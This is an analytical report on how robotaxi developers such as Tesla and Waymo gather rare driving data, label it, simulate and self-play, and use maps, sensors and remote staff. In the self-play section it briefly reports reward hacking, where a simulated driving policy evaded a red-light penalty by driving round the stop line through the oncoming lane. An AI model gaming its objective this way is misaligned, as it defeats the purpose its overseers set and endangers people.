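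In early 2020 Karpathy described how his team at Tesla taught its software to recognise stop signs behind leaves. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a summary of the talk, the boxes the software drew around these signs flickered, which was one clue that it was struggling to recognise them. Real signs don't repeatedly disappear and reappear, so a trigger, which is a test that runs in the car, can check for flicker and make the car save a clip for upload.

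To get more examples, the team used images it already had to train a detector for hidden stop signs. It sent this detector to customers' cars with instructions to return similar images, and received tens of thousands.

A detector like this can be quite inaccurate and still save a lot of work. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a hidden stop sign, and the detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other images. From 10 million images, it returns 800 real examples and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 7% of the returned images are useful, but that is about 740 times the share in the raw video. For an object a hundred times rarer, it would return eight real examples and still about 10,000 false alarms, so the rarest objects need a much more precise detector.

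Engineers label the new images and retrain the main network on them. Before the new network controls a car, it can run in shadow mode, working silently in customers' cars and recording where it would have acted differently from the driver. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla compared its silent network with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. If the driver stops at a junction where the new network found no stop sign, the clip is worth examining and goes into the next round of training.

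In 2021, Tesla went through seven rounds to prepare software that relied on cameras without radar. Its engineers spent four months developing more than 200 triggers, TechTalks reports. Some fired when the camera and radar disagreed, and others detected tunnel entrances or cars with objects on top. The final dataset contained six billion labelled objects in one million 10-second videos, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The videos add up to only about 2,800 hours of driving.

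The current search covers far more driving. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, spoke of refining "500 years of driving" into an essential portion. About 4.4 million cars would produce that much in a day if each drove for an hour. He said Tesla uses explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant checks of the model's predictions against what happened. The last method can catch events that nobody has thought of. If a trolley rolls out of a van when the software predicted an empty road, the prediction error is large even if no engineer had considered trolleys.

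Engineers can still miss a mistake when the software has high confidence in its output and the driver notices nothing wrong. For example, if the network classifies a stop sign as part of a hedge, but the driver stops anyway to let a pedestrian cross, the clip may never reach the engineers.

Waymo's driverless cars have no human driver whose choices can be compared with the software's. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate network, the Critic, that reviews recorded drives and flags poor driving. Waymo generates better responses to those events, trains the driving software on them, and tests the result in simulation before releasing it. Waymo thus has a record of mistakes its software made with nobody there to correct them, including how other road users reacted. Tesla mostly lacks such a record.

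Shadow mode can't replace the simulation step. If the silent software would have braked two seconds earlier than the car did, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

### Labelling with hindsight

By August 2021 Tesla employed more than 1,000 people to label its data, according to a transcript of the company's AI Day published by CEO Interviews. Elluswamy told the audience that the networks needed far more labels than these people could supply. Tesla and Waymo both turned to software that labels recordings automatically. Its task is easier than that of the software in the car, because it can use the whole recording, including what happened after the moment being labelled.

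Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign at 25 miles an hour. At 60 metres, leaves hide most of the sign. Four seconds later, at 15 metres, the sign is in plain view. The labelling software detects it in the later frames and calculates its position in three dimensions. Because the sign doesn't move, the software can project that position back into the earlier frames and label a patch of leaves as a stop sign, with the correct distance. The network can then train on the view in which the sign was mostly hidden. If a cyclist disappears behind a van and comes out the other side, the software can also fill in the missing part of the path. The later frames also show what the cyclist did next, which provides the correct answer for training a prediction network.

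*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a method of this kind developed at Waymo. A single lidar sweep hits only the near side of a vehicle, but later sweeps hit other sides as the self-driving car passes it. The software detects objects across many frames, gathers each object's points, and uses them to refine its bounding box. The resulting labels were clearly better than those of the best on-board detectors and about as good as human ones.

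Tesla automatically labelled clips of 45 seconds to a minute. While working to remove radar from its cars, it collected and labelled 10,000 clips within a week, a job that would have taken people several months, according to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021). Waymo now also trains "teacher" models too big to run in a car, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their output. The teacher has more computing power as well as hindsight.

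Hindsight helps much more with establishing where something was than what it meant. Tesla's AI Day presenters said that people were better at semantics and computers at geometry. A recording might show a worker holding a stop sign while the car ahead drives on, without making clear whether the worker had waved it through. The labelling network may also fail to recognise a strange object in any of the frames, and the network in the car will then learn the same mistake.

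An end-to-end model depends less on labels, because it can learn directly from how human drivers steered and braked. But the developer then has to choose which drivers to copy, and few drivers have practised handling the rarest events.

### Replaying and altering recordings

The simplest simulation reruns a real event with new software. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) showed a clip in which Tesla's software drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the human driver took over. In a simulated rerun, a newer version gave the pedestrian more room. A library of old failures helps with what Elluswamy called the "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one situation breaks another.

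Engineers can also alter the recording. Elluswamy took an ordinary highway scene and made a car on the right cut in front of the Tesla, leaving everything else the same. One recording can produce many near misses this way, with the other car cutting in earlier, later, faster or closer.

When the new software takes a different path, though, the simulator has to generate views that the real car never recorded. One common technique rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from the original video. Elluswamy and Waymo report that the images become distorted when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded path. In a plain replay, other road users also repeat what they did on the day, so a recorded driver may run into the back of a simulated car that brakes earlier than the real one did. To avoid this, the simulator needs a model of how people react, and that model may be wrong.

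### Generated worlds

A world model avoids the first difficulty by generating the views. Tesla's model takes the past video and the car's next action and produces the next images for all eight cameras. The driving network responds to those images with another action, and the two networks repeat this in a loop. Elluswamy showed a generated drive lasting six minutes. He said that almost any driving can be used to train such a simulator, because it needs to learn what follows from an action, whether or not the action was good.

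*ReSim* (2025) reports that world models trained only on expert driving tend to predict safe but inaccurate outcomes. If the driving software steers at a parked truck, for example, such a model might generate a video in which the car misses it. A driving network trained in that simulation would learn that steering at trucks is harmless. To correct this, *ReSim* adds dangerous driving from a conventional simulator to the world model's training data.

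Much of the variety in Waymo's simulations comes from data that its own fleet did not collect (Waymo, 2026). In February the company introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to generate lidar data that matches the camera images. Engineers can change the simulated car's actions, rearrange the road and its users, or set the weather by describing it in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. The company's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

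This is a serious answer to part of the stall argument, since Waymo's fleet doesn't have to encounter an elephant if other people have filmed enough of them. But a simulation may show a convincing elephant and still predict poorly where it will walk. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no measurements of how closely the generated events match real ones.

### Traffic that causes trouble on purpose

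Another approach keeps the scenery ordinary and changes how the other drivers behave. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to challenge the car under test. The team included Liu and Feng, who described the curse of rarity.

Most of the simulated cars drive like the people in a large set of recordings. At selected moments, a network makes one of them do something hostile, such as cutting in. Hostile moves therefore happen far more often than in real traffic, and a plain count of the crashes would make the tested car look terrible. The team corrects for this with a standard statistical method, importance sampling:

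estimated crash rate = average over all tests of (1 for a crash, 0 otherwise) × (chance of those events in natural traffic ÷ chance of them in the test)

If a certain cut-in happens once in 100,000 encounters in natural traffic but once in ten in the test, each crash it causes in the test counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

The basic experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million drives in simulated natural traffic and about 32,000 times per 10 million among the hostile cars, and the weighted result agreed with the natural rate. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives (about 47 million miles) in natural traffic, but only 91,000 drives (about 23,000 miles) in hostile traffic. On 25-kilometre trips, the method was still more than 900 times faster.

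The curse of rarity also affected the training of the hostile traffic. In a separate experiment, the team trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible. The network made no progress when it learned from all the data, but it learned to cause crashes after the team discarded the 99.3% of time steps without danger. This result supports Liu and Feng's theorem and shows a way around the problem, at least where a simple calculation can identify the dangerous moments.

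The team then put a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, on two test tracks in Michigan. The software received the positions of virtual cars as if they were on the track. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Each estimate would have taken more than 20 million tests in natural traffic.

These results reduce the mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock described, but they depend on the model of natural traffic. The weighting corrects for the difference between how often an event occurs in the test and how often it would occur in that model. If the model gives zero probability to a driver reversing down a slip road, the weighting cannot add that event to the estimate. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and suggest adding weather and other conditions later. They used the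 hostile traffic to test a car, and left training one with it to future work.

### Learning from copies of itself

In self-play, software learns by practising with copies of itself. According to *TerraZero* (2026), this is attractive because the surrounding traffic improves along with the driving network, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing the exercises. A team at Apple has tried self-play for driving, although streets lack the exact rules that make it easy in chess.

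In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow in which a single network controls up to 150 road users at once, including cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. They move around eight invented maps, which the simulator stretches, flips and skews at random. Each road user gets a reward for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, red lights and harsh braking. The size of each reward and penalty varies between road users, so some drive cautiously, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. None can observe the others' settings or goals.

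The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres (1 billion miles) in training, more than three times the distance Waymo's cars have driven on real roads. This took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimates the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, which comes to less than $8,000 in total. Like Feng and colleagues, the Apple team discarded uninformative experience, up to 80% of all samples.

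Some skills took nearly all of that distance to develop. In one test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without lights. At first the network managed only the right turn, and it didn't become reliable on the other routes until near the end of training.

The network then beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, two of which used recordings of real traffic, although it had never trained on human driving. On one benchmark, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The team examined each collision and judged that the network could have avoided five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the network's car or because the scenario began with a collision already under way.

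In a longer simulation, the network averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 830,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison favours the network because all the other drivers were copies of it, with their settings adjusted to prioritise safety. The simulator also supplied their positions, so the network didn't have to interpret camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they can't make claims about real roads until someone has transferred such a network to a physical car.

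Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen are working towards that in Tartu, Estonia (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026). They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Apple's, on a detailed map of the city. One trained on 630 years of simulated driving and the other on 57, compared with 9,500 for Apple's. On the standard routes of another simulator, CARLA, the networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100, while Apple's scored 93. The smaller networks and shorter training may explain some of the gap, but the team traced several failures to differences between the two simulators.

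At first the networks made no real progress in CARLA, because its cars responded to steering and acceleration differently from those in the training simulator. The team fixed this by varying both responses at random during training. Red lights were a harder problem, and about 84% of the 110 violations the team inspected happened because the two simulators applied different rules. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, while CARLA also penalised cars that had crossed the line but had not fully entered the junction when the light changed. The other 16% were reward hacking, in which software earns a good score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The stop line covered only the car's side of the road, so the car drove round the end of it through the oncoming lane.

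The red-light loophole is easy to close once someone notices it. But all these problems arose in moving from one simulator to another, and a real street probably differs from either simulator more than the two differ from each other.

Copies of a network that practise together can also settle on habits that work among themselves but confuse human drivers, for instance about who goes first at a junction. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. A little human data seems to help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), networks that practised on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of test scenarios. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving reduced this to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it less. Practising on 10,000 maps with no human data helped far more,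 reducing the rate to 3.2%, but 50,000 maps brought no further improvement.

Other researchers are working on perception. *Pictura* (2026) points out that Gigaflow gives its drivers more information than most on-board sensors can supply. Both that paper and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replace this information with simplified images rendered from the driver's viewpoint, which are quick enough to generate for large-scale self-play. These images leave out most of what makes real ones hard to interpret, such as glare, dirt and leaves in front of a stop sign.

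### What the simulators leave out

Self-play can produce standoffs and traffic jams that nobody scripted, but only from elements the simulator's designers included. Gigaflow contains road users, obstacles, lanes, traffic lights and stop lines, so more driving in it would never produce a flooded underpass or a police officer waving cars through a red light.

World models can simulate a much wider range of things, but someone still has to request the scene or write a program that does. Even a request for an obvious scene, such as a power cut, can leave out the part that matters. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the problem was that many cars needed remote staff at the same time. A simulation of one car at a junction with its traffic lights off could have gone perfectly without revealing the shortage of staff.

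The simulator also has to evaluate the car's response. A generated video of an officer's gesture is little use for training unless something establishes whether the officer meant "go" or "wait". For a near miss, the simulator can check whether the cars touched. Simulating rare situations therefore works best for unusual movements of familiar objects, and worst when the right action depends on meaning, as it does with the gesture. The stall argument is now weaker for unusual movements but keeps much of its force for situations that depend on meaning.

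### From simulation to real roads

There is little direct evidence that simulated rare events improve driving on real roads. Waymo has the strongest indirect evidence. It trains its driving software by trial and error in simulation, tests new versions there, and runs a large driverless service. But it hasn't published a comparison of cars with and without this training. It also writes that "no amount of simulation" can replicate the range of situations its driverless cars encounter. Waymo benefits from that claim because it has more driverless miles than its American rivals, but it would have little reason to play down its simulator if simulation alone were enough.

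PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that self-play lets its software practise difficult negotiations with other drivers millions of times in simulation. A separate safety layer checks the software's chosen path for collisions. The company gives no figures for how self-play affected driving on the road. Elluswamy's reruns show that newer Tesla software does better in particular situations where older versions failed, but the reruns were also done in simulation.

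Results from robotics are somewhat encouraging. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a racing drone that reached the level of human champions and a four-legged robot that crossed rough ground, both trained in simulation. These examples show that skills learned in simulation can transfer to real hardware when the main difficulty is physical. Predicting what a cyclist will do is a different problem, and a small error in a model of human behaviour is harder to detect than one in a model of friction.

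A road trial could show whether simulated practice helps with a particular hazard, but it would be slow. Suppose cars meet the hazard once in a million miles and mishandle it half the time, and simulated practice would reduce that to a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of detecting the improvement, a company would need about 58 encounters with each version of the software, or 116 million miles in all. Waymo's whole fleet would take about seven months to drive that far, and half its cars would have to go without the training during that time. Combining many kinds of hazard would give an answer sooner, but no developer appears to have published such a trial.

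## What was learned and what was built by hand

Training on recordings or in simulation produces only part of a working robotaxi. People also choose its sensors, oversee its maps, set limits that the software may not cross, and help it remotely when it requests assistance. But the learned part has grown a great deal, and several of the other parts now contain neural networks too.

### Detailed maps

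Waymo calls its detailed map a "prior", a statistician's word for what one believes before looking at new evidence. Suppose the map shows a stop sign at a corner and such entries are right 99% of the time. Leaves cover the sign, the camera software misses four out of five signs in that state, and this time it detects nothing. If the software never reports a sign that isn't there, the standard formula for updating a probability, Bayes' rule, gives

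chance that there is a sign = (0.99 × 0.8) ÷ (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

The car should still stop. Without the map, if one corner in ten has a stop sign, the same calculation gives about an 8% chance of a sign. At a corner in plain view, the software misses only one sign in a thousand. If the city has removed a mapped sign there, the calculated chance that it is still in place falls to about 9%, so the camera overrides the map. A driving network learns how to weigh its inputs rather than applying this formula, but the arithmetic shows why a map helps most when the view is poor.

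The map also saves work. If the car already has the lane lines and kerbs, its computers can devote more processing to what has changed, such as a detour. Waymo also uses maps to speed up its checks in a new city, so that it can offer driverless rides from the first trip. Much of the mapping is now automatic, and Waymo's main network can produce detailed maps from sensor data.

Tesla's cars use ordinary navigation data instead of detailed maps, and work out the lanes from their cameras. Wayve's cars also drove without detailed maps on a supervised tour of 90 cities. A network can therefore learn to work out the layout of a road as it drives. It is harder to tell how often the network gets the layout wrong, because a supervisor corrects the worst mistakes.

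### Lidar and radar beside cameras

Waymo uses several kinds of sensor mainly because they fail in different conditions. If the camera software and the lidar software each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million. But some misses have a shared cause, such as a parked van that blocks both views. If a tenth of the camera's misses have such a cause, both sensors fail together about once in 10,000 times. Adding the second sensor then reduces missed pedestrians by a factor of about ten, rather than the factor of a thousand expected if the misses were unrelated.

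Elon Musk has long argued that cameras should be enough for self-driving cars because people drive with their eyes. He also argues that extra sensors create a new problem when they disagree with the cameras. The Cruise robotaxi that hit a bus in 2023 gives him some support, because its lidar measured the bus correctly but the software rejected the measurement, so having lidar didn't prevent the crash.

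The evidence against relying on cameras alone comes mostly from Tesla's supervised cars. NHTSA reviewed crashes in which glare or material in the air had degraded the cameras' view, and found that the software either failed to detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Lidar might have prevented some of these crashes, but so might software that detected when the cameras were impaired and slowed the car down.

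For its sixth-generation cars, Waymo cut the number of cameras from 29 to 13, evidently having found that it could do without the rest. It kept all six radars and four of its five lidar units, despite the cost of lidar. While developing software that drives without lidar, Tesla has put lidar on some test cars to check the distances that its networks estimate from camera images.

### From written rules to large networks

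Until late 2023, Tesla's software for city streets used neural networks mainly to identify the car's surroundings and relied on code written by engineers for much of the path planning. Version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024, replaced this with an end-to-end model that learned from millions of video clips. According to Tesla's release notes, the change removed more than 300,000 lines of code.

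Engineers still decide how the car should drive, but with the hand-written code gone, they do much of this by choosing and weighting the training data. If most drivers in the clips roll slowly through stop signs, for example, the network will copy them. Engineers who want the car to stop fully can no longer edit a rule, so they have to select enough examples of full stops.

Waymo moved in the same direction more gradually. *EMMA* (2024), a Waymo research paper, describes a single network built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The network takes camera images and writes all its answers as text. It gives its planned path as a list of coordinates, and it can also list the objects around the car or describe the road layout. A version trained on several of these tasks together matched or beat versions trained on only one. But the network could process only a few images at a time, used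 no lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power, so it was far from ready to run a robotaxi.

In the same month, Drago Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, described a foundation model, meaning one large network that serves many purposes, as an "opportunity" (Waymo, 2024). Fourteen months later, Waymo described such a model as the basis of its driving software, its simulator and its Critic. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another is a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside the lane, for example, this component can signal that the car should turn around even though the lane is physically clear. It is too slow to steer and poor at judging space, so it only supplies hints. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths.

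These components exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. An error in the final path can lead to corrections as far back as the component that processes the sensor data. Waymo has adopted this main advantage of an end-to-end model, but it also makes the network produce a list of objects, lanes and signals that other software can read, because nobody can easily check a path against an embedding.

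A separate validation layer checks the paths the network proposes. A car that is travelling at 25 miles an hour, needs 0.2 seconds to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared will cover about 13 metres before it stops. If the network proposes to hold that speed until the car is 10 metres behind a stationary truck, the layer can reject the path on this calculation, whatever confidence the network assigns to it. The layer also checks paths against traffic law. But its checks depend on the sensing software, and if that software misses the truck, a path straight through it may pass.

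Waymo has not published how often this layer rejects a path. That rate would be excellent evidence of how far anyone could trust the network alone.

Nvidia's Alpamayo models go further towards learning everything. They take camera video and produce both a path and a written explanation of it. *Alpamayo-R1* reported that reasoning in words made the predicted path up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases, and that the model could respond in about a tenth of a second. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when he presented Alpamayo in January 2026 that a second, conventional driving system would run beside it. A safety evaluator would hand control to this simpler system whenever its confidence in Alpamayo was too low. Like Waymo, Nvidia leaves most of the driving to the network but keeps a separate safeguard that can overrule it.

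### Waymo and Tesla as a natural comparison

Comparing Waymo and Tesla gives a rough test of whether the amount of data was decisive, because Tesla collected far more data and used far fewer other aids. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of the company, Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, and its driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles through September. NHTSA (2026) put the robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 cars in October.

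| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | cameras, lidar and radar | cameras |
| Maps | detailed, made in advance | ordinary navigation data |
| Miles before driverless service to the public | about 20 million on roads | more than 7 billion supervised |
| Start of that service | October 2020 | January 2026 |
| Driverless miles by autumn 2026 | more than 300 million | nearly 2 million |
| Robotaxis in autumn 2026 | roughly 3,800 | about 1,000 |

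Tesla went driverless more than five years after Waymo, with about 350 times as many miles as Waymo had when it did so. If the number of miles had decided which company went driverless first, Tesla would have been first by a wide margin. Waymo's fleet now drives 2 million miles in less than four days.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Google started in 2009 and took more than eleven years to open its service to everyone. Tesla took a little over nine, counting from October 2016, when it announced that its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Tesla was faster by this measure, but it could use chips and research that did not exist when Google began. Launch dates also depend on how much risk a company will accept and what regulators allow, not only on how well the software drives.

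Tesla also needed software that would run on an affordable car almost anywhere its owner went, while Waymo could fit expensive sensors and choose its streets. A mile of Tesla's driving is probably less useful as training data than a mile of Waymo's. By Motorhead's reading of Tesla's reports, at least 58% of the supervised miles were on highways. But even if only 1% of Tesla's miles had been useful, that would have been 70 million, more than three times Waymo's total in 2020.

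Because the companies differ in sensors, maps, software and strategy all at once, nobody can tell from their histories which difference mattered most. Candidates include lidar and experience of running a taxi service. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had covered only about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November 2025, two months before the first monitors left. The comparison does show that a vast quantity of ordinary driving did not make up for whatever Tesla lacked. This is evidence against Musk's emphasis on billions of miles, but much weaker evidence against Kendall's view that variety matters more than volume, and hardly any against end-to-end models as such.

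### How much the remote staff do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often remote workers helped their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They were more willing to explain what happens when no help comes. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that one of Aurora's driverless trucks should pull off the freeway by itself if nobody answers its request for help.

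Waymo told Markey in its reply that about half of its remote assistants worked in the Philippines and half in the United States. Some requests are only about whether the cabin is clean or occupied, while others are for a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggested path, and it resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone answers. Staff can also prompt a car stranded on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but at the time of its reply Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

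California's data supply some of the information the companies left out. In February 2026 Waymo's whole fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week. At California's later rate of 4.9 cases per thousand miles, the 70 or so assistants on duty would have handled about 117 cases an hour, or fewer than two each. Either Waymo keeps many extra assistants on duty for busy moments, or much of their work falls outside the California count. Both are plausible, since the staff also check cabins and receive many requests that the cars then resolve without help.

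In November 2023, shortly after Cruise stopped its driverless service, The New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles, often as a precaution, and that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The figure of 1.5 covered a much wider group of workers than remote assistants.

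Waymo's cars in 2026 clearly depended less on remote help than Cruise's did, though probably not 40 times less. The companies' figures differ by a factor of 40 to 50, with Waymo's cars getting help about once every 200 miles, but Cruise counted sessions that its cars resolved alone, while the California figure for Waymo counts occasions when staff helped. If Waymo's cars resolve nine in ten requests themselves, they make a request about every 20 miles, and the gap shrinks to a factor of four or five. The staffing figures suggest an even smaller gap, since each Waymo assistant covers about 43 cars, two to three times as many as a Cruise assistant did.

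Waymo says its assistants do not deal with imminent collisions, because the car must brake or swerve long before a person could reply. The median delay in sending a message one way is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad, and the worker still has to look at the scene and respond, so assistants are unlikely to prevent many crashes at the last moment. They can still make a car safer or more dangerous by telling it what a scene means. In the case of the school bus in Austin, Markey's office notes that federal investigators found the remote worker had given the car wrong information. The car's ability to reject advice and its check against traffic law did not prevent that mistake.

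### Five crashes with a remote driver

Tesla also lets its staff drive the cars remotely. In its reply to Markey, the company described this as a last resort. It said an operator can start remote driving only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive at no more than 10 miles an hour. Motorhead counts five crashes during remote driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, finds the same five in Tesla's reports to NHTSA.

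| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Did Tesla record a remote driver in the operator field? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| July 2025, Austin | a metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | no |
| January 2026, Austin | a construction barricade | 9 mph | no |
| May 2026, Houston | a hidden tree stump | 2 mph | yes |
| August 2026, Dallas | a parked SUV | 0.4 mph | yes |
| August 2026, Austin | a dumpster in an alley | 1 mph | yes |

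The individual records mostly support the count. In NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), on the January crash, the operator field is blank, but Tesla writes that a teleoperator had taken control after the software stopped the car. A search of the operator field alone would miss this crash. The Houston case is slightly less clear than Motorhead suggests. In NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), Tesla mentions an operator who was supporting and recovering the car but does not plainly say that the operator was driving. The entry in the operator field, "Remote (Commercial / Test)", most naturally means that the operator was driving.

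Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but that was inevitable because companies file these reports only after a crash. Tesla has not disclosed how many takeovers ended well, so the five cases give no failure rate. Remote driving accounted for 5 of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counts, though surely for a much smaller share of the miles. Tight spaces and a limited view probably explain much of this difference. The car in Dallas, for instance, was wedged between a concrete mixer and the SUV.

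In four of the five cases, the operator took over after the car had stopped or could not continue on its own, and then made the mistake that caused the damage. By Motorhead's count, Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and none describes a remote human driving at the time. Those companies have avoided this kind of crash by not driving their cars remotely, so someone may have to travel to a car that remains stuck.

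### What a company could remove today

Neural networks could replace most of the hand-written code for choosing a path, and at Tesla they already have. Waymo also expanded as it gave more of this work to networks. Sutton's lesson that general methods overtake human knowledge has held up well on this point.

Detailed maps are probably the next easiest to remove. Wayve's and Tesla's software drives without them, and a network that draws its own map as it goes can replace many of their functions. Tesla's driverless service proves that a company can run robotaxis without detailed maps or lidar, but not yet that doing so is safe enough. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, ordinary drivers would have only one or two reported injuries in 2 million miles, so even a perfect record over that distance would have been weak evidence. NHTSA's concern about impaired cameras is a further reason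 for caution about removing lidar. A company that wanted to match Waymo's record would take a real risk by removing it.

The case for keeping an independent check on the network is stronger, because the check costs little once the sensors are in place and can catch errors that the network makes with high confidence. Waymo, which has the most driverless experience of any American company, calls the check non-negotiable. There is still no trial comparing the same software with and without the check. Waymo could run one safely in simulation.

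No large robotaxi service has operated without remote staff. In California alone, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about 1,760 times a day in the third quarter of 2026. If one in ten of those cases would have left a car stranded without help, the state would have had about 176 more stranded robotaxis each day. Few would have crashed, but most would have been a nuisance, and a city might not tolerate them for long.

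## What geofences show about how far the driving generalises

A robotaxi company also decides where and when its cars may drive. The boundaries it sets sometimes reflect what the software can't do, as Marcus assumes when he suggests that Waymo's approach might not work beyond a few well-mapped cities. But a company may also stop at a line because its permit ends there, because it hasn't finished testing the streets beyond it, or because it expects too few customers in that area.

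### How an operational design domain is written

Before a company can offer driverless service in California, it must describe its operational design domain to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is short and very broad. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) describes Waymo's first permit to test without a driver, which set much tighter conditions.

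| | Driverless test permit, October 2018 | Commercial domain, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | city streets, rural roads and highways | all types, including freeways, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | limits up to 65 mph | all speed limits |
| Weather | fog and light rain | all rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Hours | day and night | day and night |
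| Area | a few towns around Mountain View | the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California |

Waymo can tighten these limits at any time for some or all of its cars, for example by keeping them off certain roads during a storm. Conditions can also change mid-trip, so each car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, the regulators' term for a stop that leaves passengers and other road users in as little danger as possible. Pulling into a parking space is much safer than stopping in a freeway lane. In thickening fog or rain, the cars usually slow down rather than stop.

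California's 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Police and firefighters can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

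The area where the California DMV permits Waymo's robotaxis to drive is much larger than the area where passengers can ride. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that when the DMV enlarged the permitted area in November 2025, Waymo announced no timetable for using the new parts.

### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo's staff first drive the cars by hand to map the streets. The software then drives with a specialist at the wheel. Engineers compare its performance with an established baseline, adjust the software for local peculiarities if necessary, and test the result on the road and in simulation, according to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). Employees then ride without a specialist. Finally, Waymo admits members of the public, a few at a time at first.

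The table gives approximate dates for several cities, mostly from Waymo's announcements.

| City | Testing began | First driverless cars | Public driverless rides | Months from testing to public rides | Months from first driverless cars to public rides |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Phoenix suburbs | April 2016 | October 2017 | October 2020 | 54 | 36 |
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | early 2023 | March 2024 | 17 | 12 |
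| Austin | August 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | 19 | 12 |
| Miami | early 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 2 |
| Denver | September 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 | 12 | 2 |
| Tampa | November 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 | 10 | 2 |

The Phoenix figure is somewhat too high for a fair comparison, because a few selected riders took driverless trips there about a year before the service opened to everyone. The figures for Los Angeles and Austin are too low, because Waymo had sent cars to both cities years earlier. Even so, the time has clearly fallen. Waymo also opens more cities at once. In May 2022 it offered driverless rides in two places, according to its *Cities, freeways, airports* (2022). By July 2026 it was starting driverless employee rides in four places at once, according to Quartz (2026).

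If the stall argument were right, the tenth city would have taken about as much preparation as the second, but it took less. This is good evidence against the argument, though calendar time is only a rough measure of how much the software had to learn. By 2026 Waymo also had more cars, more money and more practice at dealing with city officials, which may have shortened the preparation. Waymo writes that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", but it gives no count of them and doesn't report how many miles it drove in each city before launch.

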